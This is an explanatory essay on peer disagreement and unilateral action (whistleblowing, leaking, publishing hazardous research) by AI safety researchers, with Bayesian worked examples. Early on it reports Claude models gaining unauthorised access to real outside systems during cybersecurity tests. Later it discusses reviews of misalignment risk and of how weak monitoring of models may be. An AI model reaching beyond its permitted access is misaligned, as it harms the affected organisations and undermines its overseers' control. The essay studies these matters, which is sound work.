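# When an AI safety researcher should act on a judgment most peers reject

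## What is at stake when a researcher acts against the judgment of peers?

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Occasionally one of them concludes that a warning, a disclosure, a publication or a protest would do good, while most colleagues with the same information think it would do harm. The researcher can often go ahead anyway, because many such acts need nobody else's consent. Part of the problem is how to respond when someone equally well placed to judge reaches a different conclusion, which philosophers study as peer disagreement. The other part is that one member of a group can act alone although the effects fall on everyone.

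### What safety researchers do and what they can see

Much of the work consists of testing AI models and going through records of what they did. For example, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, describes four occasions on which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. Staff found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the logs of a model's sessions. While assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, they came across transcripts that the first search had missed and found the fourth incident in them. They then searched about 481 million transcripts,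 filtering first for signs of internet access and then using Claude to review the 9.2 million that remained. They found no other case as serious.

Nobody without access to Anthropic's internal records could have run those searches. Two years earlier, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies had written in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) that the companies held substantial non-public information about what their systems could do and how well their safeguards worked. They added that the companies then had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society.

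Companies have reasons to keep some safety information private. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that some of its safety information could help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. As a partial remedy, it lets outside evaluators examine the internal evidence and publish their conclusions. In October 2026, it began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Earlier that year, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment that METR published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

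Such arrangements only partly close the gap between insiders and the public. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The terms also vary between reviews. Anthropic could have vetoed the entire *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote for METR, but it redacted nothing.

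A safety researcher and their colleagues may disagree about the same evidence without either side having been careless. METR wrote that much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained significantly uncertain. In a companion piece, the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

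### Disagreeing about a belief and disagreeing about an act

People can disagree about what is true or about what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) separates the two cases by the options open to each person. A person can believe a claim, disbelieve it or suspend judgment, but can only perform a possible act or not perform it. Someone who suspends judgment about whether to act is, for the time being, not acting.

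The encyclopedia's example is a doctor, Laksha, who must choose between continuing a patient's medication and operating. Some of the colleagues she consults favour surgery and others favour medication, but none firmly, and all agree that it is a close call. Laksha should probably suspend judgment about which treatment is better. But she still has a patient to treat, and if she spends several more days investigating, she has in effect decided against surgery for those days.

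A researcher who cannot tell whether a warning would help is in much the same position. While the researcher deliberates, nobody hears the warning. Waiting does have an advantage, because the researcher can usually speak later but cannot take back information already shared. That advantage shrinks as a deadline approaches, such as a company's planned release of the model in question.

People who disagree about whether to do X can instead ask whether the sentence "We should do X" is true. This turns a dispute about an act into a dispute about a claim, so the same reasoning can apply to both. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that "We should do X", "I should do X" and "X is the best thing for us to do" have different meanings. A safety researcher, for example, may think that the best outcome would be for a regulator to see a certain document, and still deny that "I should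 hand it over", because of a promise of confidentiality or because the decision belongs to someone else.

### Four ways of acting alone

A unilateral act is one that a single member of a group can carry out even if the others object, and that affects them all. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) analyses situations in which several people can each carry out such an act, and all want to serve the common good but disagree only about whether the act would serve it. Here too, the assumption is that the researcher and the colleagues are all trying to prevent harm.

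Four kinds of unilateral act come up repeatedly in AI safety. Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone who can respond, such as the board or a regulator. Leaking means releasing confidential material without authority, usually to the press or the public. Publishing hazardous research means releasing true findings that could help someone do damage. A researcher may also protest or resign in public, which need not reveal any secret. The table compares typical cases.

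| Act | Who decides what happens next | Can the researcher undo it? | How many people could do it? | Who bears the cost of a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | The board, regulator or other body that receives the report | Partly: the recipient can drop the matter, but still knows what the report contained | Anyone who knows of the danger and can reach a suitable recipient | The researcher, and anyone the report wrongly accuses |
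| Leaking | Journalists and editors, then the public | No | Anyone with access to the material | People whom the material exposes or endangers, the company, and the researcher if identified |
| Publishing hazardous research | Every reader able to use the findings | No | Anyone who has the findings or can reproduce them | Mainly strangers who had no say |
| Protesting or resigning publicly | The public, the employer and the colleagues who stay | Partly: the researcher can retract a statement, and may or may not get the job back | Any employee can resign, and anyone can protest | The researcher first, then colleagues who lose a member or some credibility |

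The number of people able to act matters because it takes only one of them to do it. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if several news outlets hold the same sensitive document, it becomes public as soon as one of them decides that the public interest outweighs the risk. Their historical example is the publication of how the hydrogen bomb works. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew this, and each had decided to keep it secret. The staff of a magazine, *The Progressive*, then pieced the mechanism together and printed it because they believed that nuclear secrecy kept an important policy out of public view, and none of the four governments could undo the publication.

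A whistleblower leaves more of the decision to others. A regulator who receives a mistaken report can investigate and close the file, which would prevent most of the error's consequences. The researcher's own losses may be harder to repair. AIWI, an organisation that supports insiders who raise concerns about AI, has collected six cases of people who gave their names and sixteen in which insiders spoke anonymously through journalists. Among those named, Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI without signing a promise not to criticise the company, which put at risk about $2 million in shares, 85% of his family's net worth. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remained out of work. AIWI worked from public sources and chose these 22 cases from more than 70 it had reviewed, so they illustrate what people can lose by speaking up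 but cannot be used to estimate how often such warnings are mistaken.

Public resignation is the mildest of the four in one respect, since colleagues who disagree can stay and say so, but it can still affect all of those colleagues. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged after Jacob Coxon announced his departure from Anthropic in September 2026.

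### A team of nine

Suppose nine safety researchers at an AI company have seen a worrying test result. One thinks that showing it to an outside evaluator without the company's permission would do more good than harm, and the other eight think the opposite. Any of the nine could send the result, and no one could recall it once the evaluator had read it.

Both views seem reasonable. The evaluator might recognise a danger that the company has underestimated. But the result might come from a fault in the test, the file might contain details useful to an attacker, or the company might respond by cutting back the evaluator's access. The act also falls between two of the four kinds, whistleblowing and leaking. The recipient is able to respond to the danger, as in whistleblowing, but the researcher releases confidential material without authority, as in leaking. Employers can take such acts seriously.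 According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. One of them said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, while OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information.

In this example, before anyone on the team forms a judgment, there is a 50% chance that showing the result would do more good than harm. Each of the nine is right about questions of this kind 70% of the time, whichever answer is correct. They are therefore epistemic peers, meaning they are about equally likely to be right on the question in dispute. Peers can still differ, since one may know more about the test and another may have spent longer on the question, as long as these advantages balance out. The 70% applies to each person separately and does not specify how often several of them are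 wrong together.

A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The claim here is "Showing the result would do more good than harm", and everyone starts with a credence of 0.5. Suppose there are 1,000 situations like this one. Disclosure would do good in 500 of them, and the researcher recognises this in 350. It would do harm in the other 500, but the researcher wrongly judges that it would do good in 150. The researcher therefore favours disclosure 500 times and is right 350 times. After coming to favour disclosure, but before learning what the others think, the researcher should have a credence of 350/500, or 0.7.

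Odds carry the same information as a ratio, the chance that the claim is true against the chance that it is false. A credence of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1 to 1, and a credence of 0.7 to odds of 7 to 3. To turn odds back into a credence, one divides the first number by the sum of both, so that 7 to 3 becomes 7/10. Odds are convenient because a new piece of evidence multiplies them. The multiplier is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The researcher would favour disclosure with probability 0.7 if it would do good and 0.3 if it would do harm, which gives:

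starting odds × multiplier = 1/1 × 0.7/0.3 = 7/3

For a colleague who judges against disclosure, the multiplier is 0.3/0.7, which gives odds of 3 to 7 and a credence of 0.3. So before the nine compare their views, one has a credence of 0.7 in the claim and the other eight each have 0.3. All nine have handled their own evidence correctly.

Then they talk, and the researcher learns how the other eight have judged. The researcher now has to decide whether to keep a credence of 0.7 or lower it, and by how much. Each colleague's opinion is evidence about the claim, because each is right more often than not.

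What the researcher should do depends not only on their credence but also on how much good a justified disclosure would do, how much harm a mistaken one would cause, whether a colleague might go to the evaluator anyway, and whether one member of a team has the right to decide for the rest. A researcher whose credence stayed at 0.7 might still keep the result inside the company if a mistaken disclosure would be a disaster and a justified one would help only modestly. Another, whose credence had dropped to 0.3, might still send it to the evaluator if the possible danger were very great and a false alarm would do little harm.

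## How much should disagreement from equals lower one's confidence?

The simplest case involves only one of the eight colleagues, whose credence is 0.3 when the researcher's is 0.7. Conciliationists think the researcher should move towards the colleague's credence, while philosophers who hold a steadfast view think the researcher may stay at 0.7. Several positions lie in between.

### Giving both opinions equal weight

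On the equal weight view, the best-known form of conciliationism, a peer's opinion counts for exactly as much as one's own. The standard example is a restaurant bill. In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen imagines two friends who add a 20% tip, split the total and round up to the nearest dollar, all in their heads. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, a calculator showed that each was right equally often. Tonight one gets $43 and the other $45, and neither is more tired or has drunk more wine. Even most opponents of conciliationism accept that the first friend should now be hardly more confident of $43 than of $45.

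The friends compromise on how confident to be in each answer, rather than settling on $44. Croce's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* gives the example of a couple who disagree about whether they spent last year's holiday in Italy. If one has a credence of 0.8 and the other 0.4, both should move to 0.6. By the same method, the researcher and the colleague should both move to 0.5.

One argument for the view compares people to instruments. If two equally reliable thermometers in the same room read 75 and 72, it would be irrational to trust the second merely because you are holding it. *More Hope for Conciliationism* retells another argument, from the philosopher Adam Elga, using two copy-editors who check the same long series of articles. If one of them decides to be 70% confident that she is right whenever they disagree, then after 100 disagreements she would credit herself with about 70 correct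 answers and her colleague with at most 30. She would conclude that she was a much better editor than her colleague, without anyone having checked which of them was right.

Justin also borrows a calculation from Brandon Carey. The two editors agree and are right 80% of the time, agree and are wrong 10% of the time, and disagree in the remaining 10%, when each is right half the time. Each is therefore right in 85% of all cases. Once they discover a disagreement, they know that they are in the last group, where each is right 50% of the time. Merely realising that a colleague could disagree doesn't lower the 85% figure, because disagreement was possible in every case.

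### The Independence principle and absurd answers

The equal weight view depends on the Independence principle. Under this principle, when deciding how far to trust someone's opinion on a claim, one must set aside the reasoning behind one's own opinion on it. Christensen wants to exclude arguments such as "Disclosure would do good, my colleague denies it, so my colleague is wrong and I can ignore them." Anyone could use that argument against anyone who disagrees, so a beginner could use it to dismiss every expert in the field. The researcher may still discount the colleague's opinion for other reasons, for example because the colleague was exhausted or read only half of the test's transcripts.

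The principle seems to give the wrong result when a peer's answer is absurd. In a case by Jennifer Lackey, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, she is counting how many people from her department will attend a conference. Two are going on Wednesday and two on Thursday, so she concludes that four are going. Harry, a colleague of six years, replies that 2 + 2 does not equal 4. It would be ridiculous for her to become unsure of the sum.

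Lackey concludes that how much to lower one's confidence depends on how well justified the belief was before the disagreement. Someone who has done a sum once in their head should give a peer's answer equal weight, but someone whose belief has very strong support may use that support to conclude that the other person is not a peer on this question. This justificationist view rejects Independence.

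Christensen agrees that Lackey should keep her belief, but thinks she can do so without breaking the rule. Suppose one of the friends at the restaurant works out the bill on paper, checks it, repeats it on a calculator and gets $43 every time. The other, who seems to have been just as careful, says $45. Two people this careful almost never get different answers, so something odd must have happened. Perhaps one of them is joking, lying, badly confused or only pretending to check. The first friend can rule out most of these possibilities about herself but not about the other. She could have gone through this reasoning before seeing the bill, because it doesn't depend on the answer being $43.

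The same reasoning achieves little after quick mental arithmetic, as some invented figures show. Suppose each friend makes an ordinary slip 5% of the time and gives a wrong answer for some odd reason 0.1% of the time. The first friend can reduce the second figure to 0.01% for herself by introspection. If the two disagree, the chance that the other friend is wrong is 5.1/(5.1 + 5.01), or 50.4%. Careful checking might cut ordinary slips to one in a million. Odd reasons would then explain nearly every disagreement, and the chance that the other friend is wrong would be about 91%.

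A peer's disagreement can sharply lower one's confidence even in a strongly justified belief, as another of Christensen's cases shows. You hold one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets, and to find its entry number you must add up three numbers printed on it. I add them, get a total that doesn't match the winning number, and become even surer that you have lost. You add them too and say that you have won. Suppose each of us adds wrongly once in 100 attempts, and a wrong total is equally likely to be any of the million entries. If you are wrong, you made a slip that happened to produce the winning number, which has a probability of 1/100 × 1/1,000,000. If I am wrong, the ticket won and I made a slip, which has a probability of 1/1,000,000 × 1/100. These probabilities are equal, so assuming you aren't joking, my near certainty should fall to about 50%.

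Thomas Kelly objects that Independence would make us take people seriously when they deny well-documented history. Justin answers with a narrower principle, which excludes only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question. In his example, an editor named Max tells his colleague Rory that the Black Death never happened. The two are peers on common historical knowledge, so Rory must set that knowledge aside, but she may rely on a magazine article she has just read about the plague. Justin concedes that the problem returns if Max has read the same article. Christensen's explanation works better for that version, since Max is still more likely to be joking than to have sincerely weighed the evidence and concluded that the plague never happened.

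None of this gives the researcher much reason to hold out. Capable people often make ordinary errors on questions like whether disclosure would do more good than harm, and each member of the team does so 30% of the time. Christensen adds that people almost never disagree about beliefs like 2 + 2 = 4, so being entitled to stand firm on those does not entitle someone to stand firm on controversial questions.

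### Does the original evidence still count?

Kelly's main complaint about the equal weight view is that it lets people's opinions override the evidence. Christensen retells two of Kelly's cases. In the first, the evidence supports a credence of 0.2, but one peer arrives at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. If they split the difference, both end at 0.5, and it no longer seems to matter that only one of them reasoned well. In the second, the evidence again supports 0.2, but the peers arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. They compromise on 0.8, which is as badly supported as their original credences.

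Kelly therefore proposes the total evidence view, on which peers must weigh the original evidence together with their disagreement about it. A peer's opinion is higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well one has reasoned rather than about the question itself. On this view, Right should move up from 0.2 but stay below 0.5.

Christensen replies that the equal weight view covers only the proper response to one piece of evidence, the peer's opinion. Someone who began with a blunder and then responded properly to a colleague has still blundered, so Wrong's 0.5 is less rational than Right's. He also accepts that a bystander who read the evidence correctly and then heard from both peers should end below 0.5. But Right is one of those peers, so of the two opinions, only Wrong's can serve as a check on her reasoning. Christensen compares her to someone in a drug trial who may have taken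 a pill that distorts algebra. Only that person has a reason to doubt their own algebra.

Even if Kelly is correct about what Right should believe, his view is hard for the researcher to use. Right and Wrong each think they have read the evidence properly, and the researcher cannot tell by introspection whether they are in Right's position or Wrong's. The researcher can go through the evidence again, preferably with the colleague, but that is good advice on any of these views.

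Kelly had earlier defended a steadfast position, the right reasons view. He argued that opposing opinions from two equals cancel out, leaving only the original evidence, so a person who read it correctly need not become less confident. He later gave up this view because the two opposing opinions are themselves a reason to be less sure. The view also permits someone to hold out against every peer and every expert, which many philosophers find unacceptable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

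Other steadfast philosophers appeal to self-trust. David Enoch argues that people have to reason from their own beliefs, since they have nowhere else to start. When a peer disagrees, he would lower his confidence in the claim and in both people's reliability, but more so in the peer's. Justin objects that this counts the disagreement twice. A disagreement can be a sign that I made a mistake or that my peer did, but once I blame my peer, it gives me little further reason to change my mind. Self-trust would also seem to let a novice stand firm against an expert.

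Another steadfast argument is that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one credence, so the researcher and the colleague might both be reasonable, and their disagreement need not expose a mistake. Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, answer that the disagreement still shows that one of them is further from the truth. Being close to the truth matters more than being reasonable to a researcher who has to decide what to do, because sending the file will help or harm people regardless of how reasonable the decision was. Some steadfast philosophers also rely on evidence that one person has and cannot fully share, which bears on whether the two were peers to begin with.

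The table applies the main positions to the researcher and one colleague.

| Position | The researcher's credence after hearing the colleague's 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Equal weight | 0.5, unless there is an independent reason to trust one of them more |
| Total evidence | Between 0.5 and whatever the original evidence supports |
| Right reasons | Whatever the original evidence supports, which is 0.7 only if the researcher read it correctly |
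| Self-trust | Below 0.7, but nearer to it than to 0.3 |
| Justificationist | About 0.5, because a credence of 0.7 is far from the near certainty of 2 + 2 = 4 |

### The calculation for one dissenter

For the team of nine, the known error rates make it possible to calculate the answer without first choosing a philosophical position. Disclosure would do good in 500 of the 1,000 imagined situations. In 500 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 105 of these, the researcher rightly favours it and the colleague wrongly opposes it. Disclosure would do harm in the other 500, and in 500 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 105 of them the researcher wrongly favours it while the colleague rightly opposes it. The two therefore disagree in this way 210 times, and the researcher is right in 105 of them, or 50%. In odds:

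1/1 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 1/1

Now suppose the researcher is right 80% of the time and the colleague still 70%. The researcher is right in 500 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 120 of their disagreements and wrong in 500 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 70. The researcher's confidence should therefore fall from 80% to 120/190, or about 63%, even though the colleague is somewhat less reliable.

Averaging 0.8 and 0.3 gives 0.55, not 0.63. Averaging does even worse when people agree. If the colleague also favoured disclosure, the average of 0.8 and 0.7 would be 0.75, so the researcher would become less confident on hearing a second person agree. The calculation from error rates gives 280/310, or about 90%. Christensen similarly argues that someone with a credence of 0.92 should become more confident when a peer independently reaches 0.91, because the peer has in effect checked the reasoning. Treating two people as equals therefore does not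 always mean taking the midpoint.

The multiplication is valid only if one person's mistake doesn't make the other's more likely. This assumption matters much more with eight colleagues than with one.

In *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, Mulligan argues that philosophers should stop choosing between conciliation and steadfastness based on a few examples. He uses Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the multiplication of odds, to work out how much the researcher's confidence should change. The answer depends on how likely the colleague would be to hold their opinion if the claim were true, and how likely if it were false. An infallible colleague would settle the question, while one who guessed at random would leave the researcher's confidence at 0.7.

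These probabilities become difficult to estimate when there are several colleagues, so Mulligan recommends a simpler formula by Christian Genest and Mark Schervish. For one colleague it is:

new credence = old credence + λ × (credence the colleague reports − credence one expected to hear)

Here λ (lambda) measures how much the colleague can add to what one already knows. In the formula, how much one's belief changes depends on how surprising the colleague's opinion is. In Mulligan's example, he thinks a tax rise on the rich is just and expects a conservative colleague to call it unjust. If the colleague does, Mulligan learns little, but if the colleague approves of the tax, Mulligan should become more confident that it is just.

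The formula also reproduces the result for the team. A researcher with a credence of 0.7 should think the probability that the colleague will agree is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The colleague will report either 0.7 or 0.3, so the expected report is 0.58 × 0.7 + 0.42 × 0.3 = 0.532. With λ at about 0.862, a report of 0.3 lowers the researcher's credence to 0.5, while a report of 0.7 raises it to about 0.845, a smaller change because the researcher was expecting agreement.

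Mulligan can also account for the standard examples. Setting λ at 0.5 in the restaurant example gives the equal weight view, and setting it near zero for 2 + 2 gives a steadfast one. The difficulty is choosing λ. A researcher who chooses it after hearing a colleague's opinion could set it near zero for anyone who disagrees, and so never change their mind. Preventing that still requires something like the Independence principle.

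A steadfast researcher might instead dispute the 70%, since it is an average over many questions and the evidence on this one might be unusually clear. But clear evidence would normally help the colleague as well. If both are right 90% of the time on questions this clear, their opposing judgments still cancel out, and the researcher's confidence should be 50%. To stay above 50%, the researcher needs a reason to think the evidence was clearer to them than to the colleague.

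### Disagreement about conciliationism itself

A well-known objection applies conciliationism to itself. Justin quotes a recent version by Jonathan Dixon. If conciliationism is true, peers who disagree about a claim should suspend judgment on it. Philosophers who are peers disagree about conciliationism, so they should suspend judgment on that too. Dixon adds that any defence of the view will almost certainly rely on some premise that other philosophers dispute, so the same argument will apply to the defence.

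One reply is that a principle can be true even if people sometimes have good reason to doubt it. Christensen gives the example of someone who accepts a claim after thinking about it casually for ten minutes, then learns that 1,000 people, most of them cleverer and better informed, have studied it at length and independently rejected it. Surely anyone in this position should stop believing the claim. Yet if 1,000 such people rejected that principle, anyone who followed it would have to give it up. Few people would conclude from this that the principle is false.

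Elga instead exempts conciliationism from its own demands, arguing that any fundamental principle about how to form beliefs must assume its own correctness. Critics call the exemption arbitrary, and it does look like the kind of special treatment that conciliationists deny everyone else.

Justin replies by replacing suspension of judgment with degrees of confidence. Suppose ten equally qualified philosophers consider conciliationism. Eight have a credence of 0.8 in it and two have 0.1. If they all move to the average, they end at 0.66, so they can follow the view and still think it is probably true. Conciliationism therefore need not undermine itself, but whether it does depends on how many philosophers reject it and how firmly. Justin does not offer a count, but he describes its recent reception as largely negative, so a conciliationist should probably hold the view with only moderate confidence.

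The researcher can accept that and still end at 50%. The figure of 105 in 210 follows from the two people's error rates and ordinary probability, so a philosopher who rejects conciliationism must either accept the figure or challenge an assumption behind it.

### Pursuing a hypothesis and acting on it

If scientists always moved towards their peers' views, they might abandon good ideas too early. Cocchiaro and Trpin point out that many philosophers of science defend the stubbornness that conciliationists criticise. They cite Kevin Zollman's computer models, in which scientists who resist strong evidence against a favoured theory prolong the disagreement and so prevent the community from settling on a mistaken consensus. In *Scientific Disagreements*, Šešelja (2026) gives an example of the opposite, in which scientists in North America would not tolerate research on continental drift, the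 theory that the continents move, and this set inquiry back.

These benefits come from dissenters' work, which people can do without believing they are right. A scientist may reasonably spend years on a hypothesis they think has a 20% chance of being true, if it would matter a great deal if true and few others are testing it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, arguments that disagreement should lower confidence concern what to believe, and do not settle which ideas deserve further research. In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues likewise distinguish norms for belief from norms for inquiry.

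Cocchiaro and Trpin think that sticking to one's view despite disagreement makes most sense when more evidence is likely to arrive. Two research teams with rival explanations of a rare disease should probably both keep pursuing their own. If two friends disagree about whether a car was a Jeep or a Land Rover, and it has already driven off, they have nothing further to investigate and should both become less sure.

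By that standard, the dissenting member of the team of nine has good reason to keep working. They can rerun the test, look for the suspected fault, ask someone elsewhere in the company to reproduce the result, and find out what would change the other eight's minds. If the dissenter is wrong, the team has lost some time. Sending the file to the evaluator might also produce new evidence, but if sending it is a mistake, nobody can take the file back, and other people may suffer for it.

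A dispute from early in the COVID-19 pandemic shows how persisting in a disagreement can both help research and put other people at risk. Johan Giesecke, an adviser to Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson, who led a COVID-19 research team at Imperial College London, disagreed about how deadly the disease was and whether strict measures would save many lives in the long run. Cocchiaro and Trpin suggest that the two men's persistence may have encouraged different lines of research and helped to test two public health strategies. But according to a 2022 evaluation they quote, several studies had found that stricter measures would have significantly reduced the human toll in Sweden. Cocchiaro and Trpin warn that scientists whose findings influence policy have to consider what happens to other people if they persist and are wrong.

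Another argument against the firmest steadfast views starts from the premise that it is rational to act for the sake of a goal only if one is confident enough that the conditions for success hold. Suppose two equally reliable engineers separately calculate whether a bridge can carry a loaded lorry. The first has a credence of 0.95 that it can, and would need at least 0.9 to send the lorry across. The second then announces that the bridge will collapse. If a peer's disagreement never gives anyone a reason to be less confident, the first engineer is still at 0.95 and may still send the lorry across. That seems plainly irrational, at least until the two have compared their calculations. A conciliationist can explain this by saying that the disagreement has lowered the first engineer's credence below 0.9.

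The argument depends on the reader sharing that reaction to the case, and it does not count against more moderate views such as Enoch's, under which the first engineer would lose some confidence. It also does not mean that every act requires near certainty. If the researcher needs a credence of 0.6 to send the file, disagreement from one equally reliable colleague is enough to rule out sending it for now. Rerunning the test requires much less confidence, because the researcher will learn something whatever the result.

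## Who counts as a peer, and do the peers really disagree?

The calculation for the researcher and one colleague used the assumption that each is right 70% of the time. In a real team, nobody knows how often each person is right. The researcher has to judge how reliable the others are on this question and find out what they think, which can be hard when some of them say nothing.

### What makes someone a peer

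The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight things that affect how likely someone is to answer a question correctly: cognitive ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent, distractions, biases, attentiveness and intellectual virtues.

On the team of nine, whoever ran the test has probably read the most transcripts. A colleague who used to work in security may know better what an attacker could do with the file, and one who has worked with the outside evaluator may know how it treats unsolicited material. All of this knowledge bears on the claim "Showing the result would do more good than harm", which depends on whether the danger is real, what the evaluator would do, whether the file could help an attacker and how the company would respond. The researcher who knows the test best may still judge the company's response poorly, because skill at testing models is little help in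 predicting what executives will do. That researcher may easily carry confidence about the test over to the whole claim.

A track record would be the most direct evidence of reliability, but few teams face the same kind of question often enough to have one. Someone guessing at random on ten yes-or-no questions would get at least seven right about 17% of the time, so a colleague's record of seven out of ten could be luck. It is also often unclear who was right, since nobody sees what would have happened if the team had decided differently. According to the encyclopedia, people in most disagreements have little evidence about whether the other person is a peer. A researcher with no particular reason to rate a colleague higher or lower should treat the two of them as roughly equal.

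### Equal before a disagreement and equal after it

Two people are likelihood peers on a claim if they are equally likely to judge it correctly. They are conditional peers if, given that they disagree, each is equally likely to be right.

In one example, I am very confident that global warming is happening. I think Taylor is as likely as I am to judge this correctly, because she knows and respects the expert consensus about as much as I do. That makes her my likelihood peer. But I also think that if she turned out to deny it, there is a 95% chance that I would be right, so she is not my conditional peer.

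In the other case, Janice and Danny took the same mathematics classes and got nearly the same grades. When their homework answers differed, each was right 40% of the time, and both were wrong the other 20%. If they now disagree about a typical problem and neither has had an advantage, they are peers in both senses. Danny should have a credence of only 0.4 in his own answer, since both may be wrong.

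Odds help to explain why Taylor's case is different. Suppose the expert consensus alone makes the odds of global warming 19 to 1, before either person's own judgment counts, and each of us is right with probability r. If I judge that it is happening and Taylor judges that it isn't, then:

19/1 × r/(1 − r) × (1 − r)/r = 19/1

In Taylor's case, our two opinions cancel, and the consensus leaves me at 95%. The nine researchers started from odds of 1 to 1, so when the researcher's opinion and a colleague's cancel, the odds are still even. To claim the same advantage as in Taylor's case, the researcher would need support from outside their own reading of the file, such as a record of similar disclosures that nearly all did good. The colleague might know that record too, and might have noticed why this case is different.

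### Evidence that others cannot see

Evidence that a colleague lacks can justify staying more confident. Suppose only the researcher has read a certain transcript, and they were three times as likely to find it if disclosure would do good as if it would do harm. The two opinions still cancel, but the transcript leaves odds of 3 to 1 that disclosure would do good, or a credence of 0.75. If the colleague reads it and still objects, the researcher loses most of that advantage, because the two now disagree about what the transcript means. Colleagues may have private evidence too, so the researcher should ask for it before relying on their own.

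In METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, private evidence changed part of an assessment. In the public version, *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models posed little risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its reasons were that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its precautions would probably prevent catastrophic harm from other kinds of misalignment.

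Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed the internal version of the report, also thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. In a poll that asked only whether the risk was low, Anthropic and the reviewers would have agreed. They could disagree about a much more capable model, because the reviewers' main reason would no longer apply.

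Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led the reviewers to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider who had read only the public version might have reasoned just as carefully and trusted the monitoring more. The outsider was not the reviewers' peer on that point, and could not check whether they had interpreted the examples well. Even the reviewers had seen only one internal document. METR had extensive non-public data for its November review of a different section.

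In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Readers would still have to trust the evaluators not to lie, but they could judge the difficult scientific questions themselves. She expects this to help companies learn from one another, to bring in scientists who gain less from fast AI development, and to make it easier to tell which evaluators are competent. She accepts that companies' secrets and evaluators' limited time make complete openness impossible.

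The same difficulty arises inside a company. A researcher who claims to have seen evidence that colleagues haven't may be telling the truth, but colleagues who cannot see it can't tell whether it is strong or the researcher has misread it. Before relying on the evidence, the researcher can look for someone else who is allowed to read it and ask for an independent opinion.

### Which group to count

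Eight of the nine team members oppose sending the file, and only the researcher favours it. Suppose the researcher describes the dilemma, without confidential details, to 30 safety researchers elsewhere, and 20 of them favour sending it. Across both groups, 21 people are now in favour and 18 against. The researcher is now in the majority but has learned nothing new about the test. The outsiders have not seen the file, so they are poor judges of whether the result is genuine, but some may know more than the team about how evaluators handle such material.

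Surveys show how much a majority depends on who is asked. In August 2026, Anthropic's researchers put mostly the same questions to 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of the company's staff, according to a summary by PyTorchKR (2026), a Korean developers' forum. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) reported in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff but only 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. An employee who doubts this disagrees with nearly all of their colleagues but with a minority of the public.

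The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do, but different experience of using it. Among US adults who used AI at work, 26% said that it cut the time a task took to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. That experience may make the staff better judges of where AI is heading, but they also share an interest in its success, which could lead many of them to make the same mistake. Over half of the staff, but 5% of US workers, thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four-fifths of the work they do now. Some of that gap comes from asking people about their own jobs, so both groups could be right.

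That survey was about capabilities and work. A much-cited source for opinions on catastrophe is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. In late 2023 they asked some of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. The wording evidently affected the answers, and both figures predate today's models.

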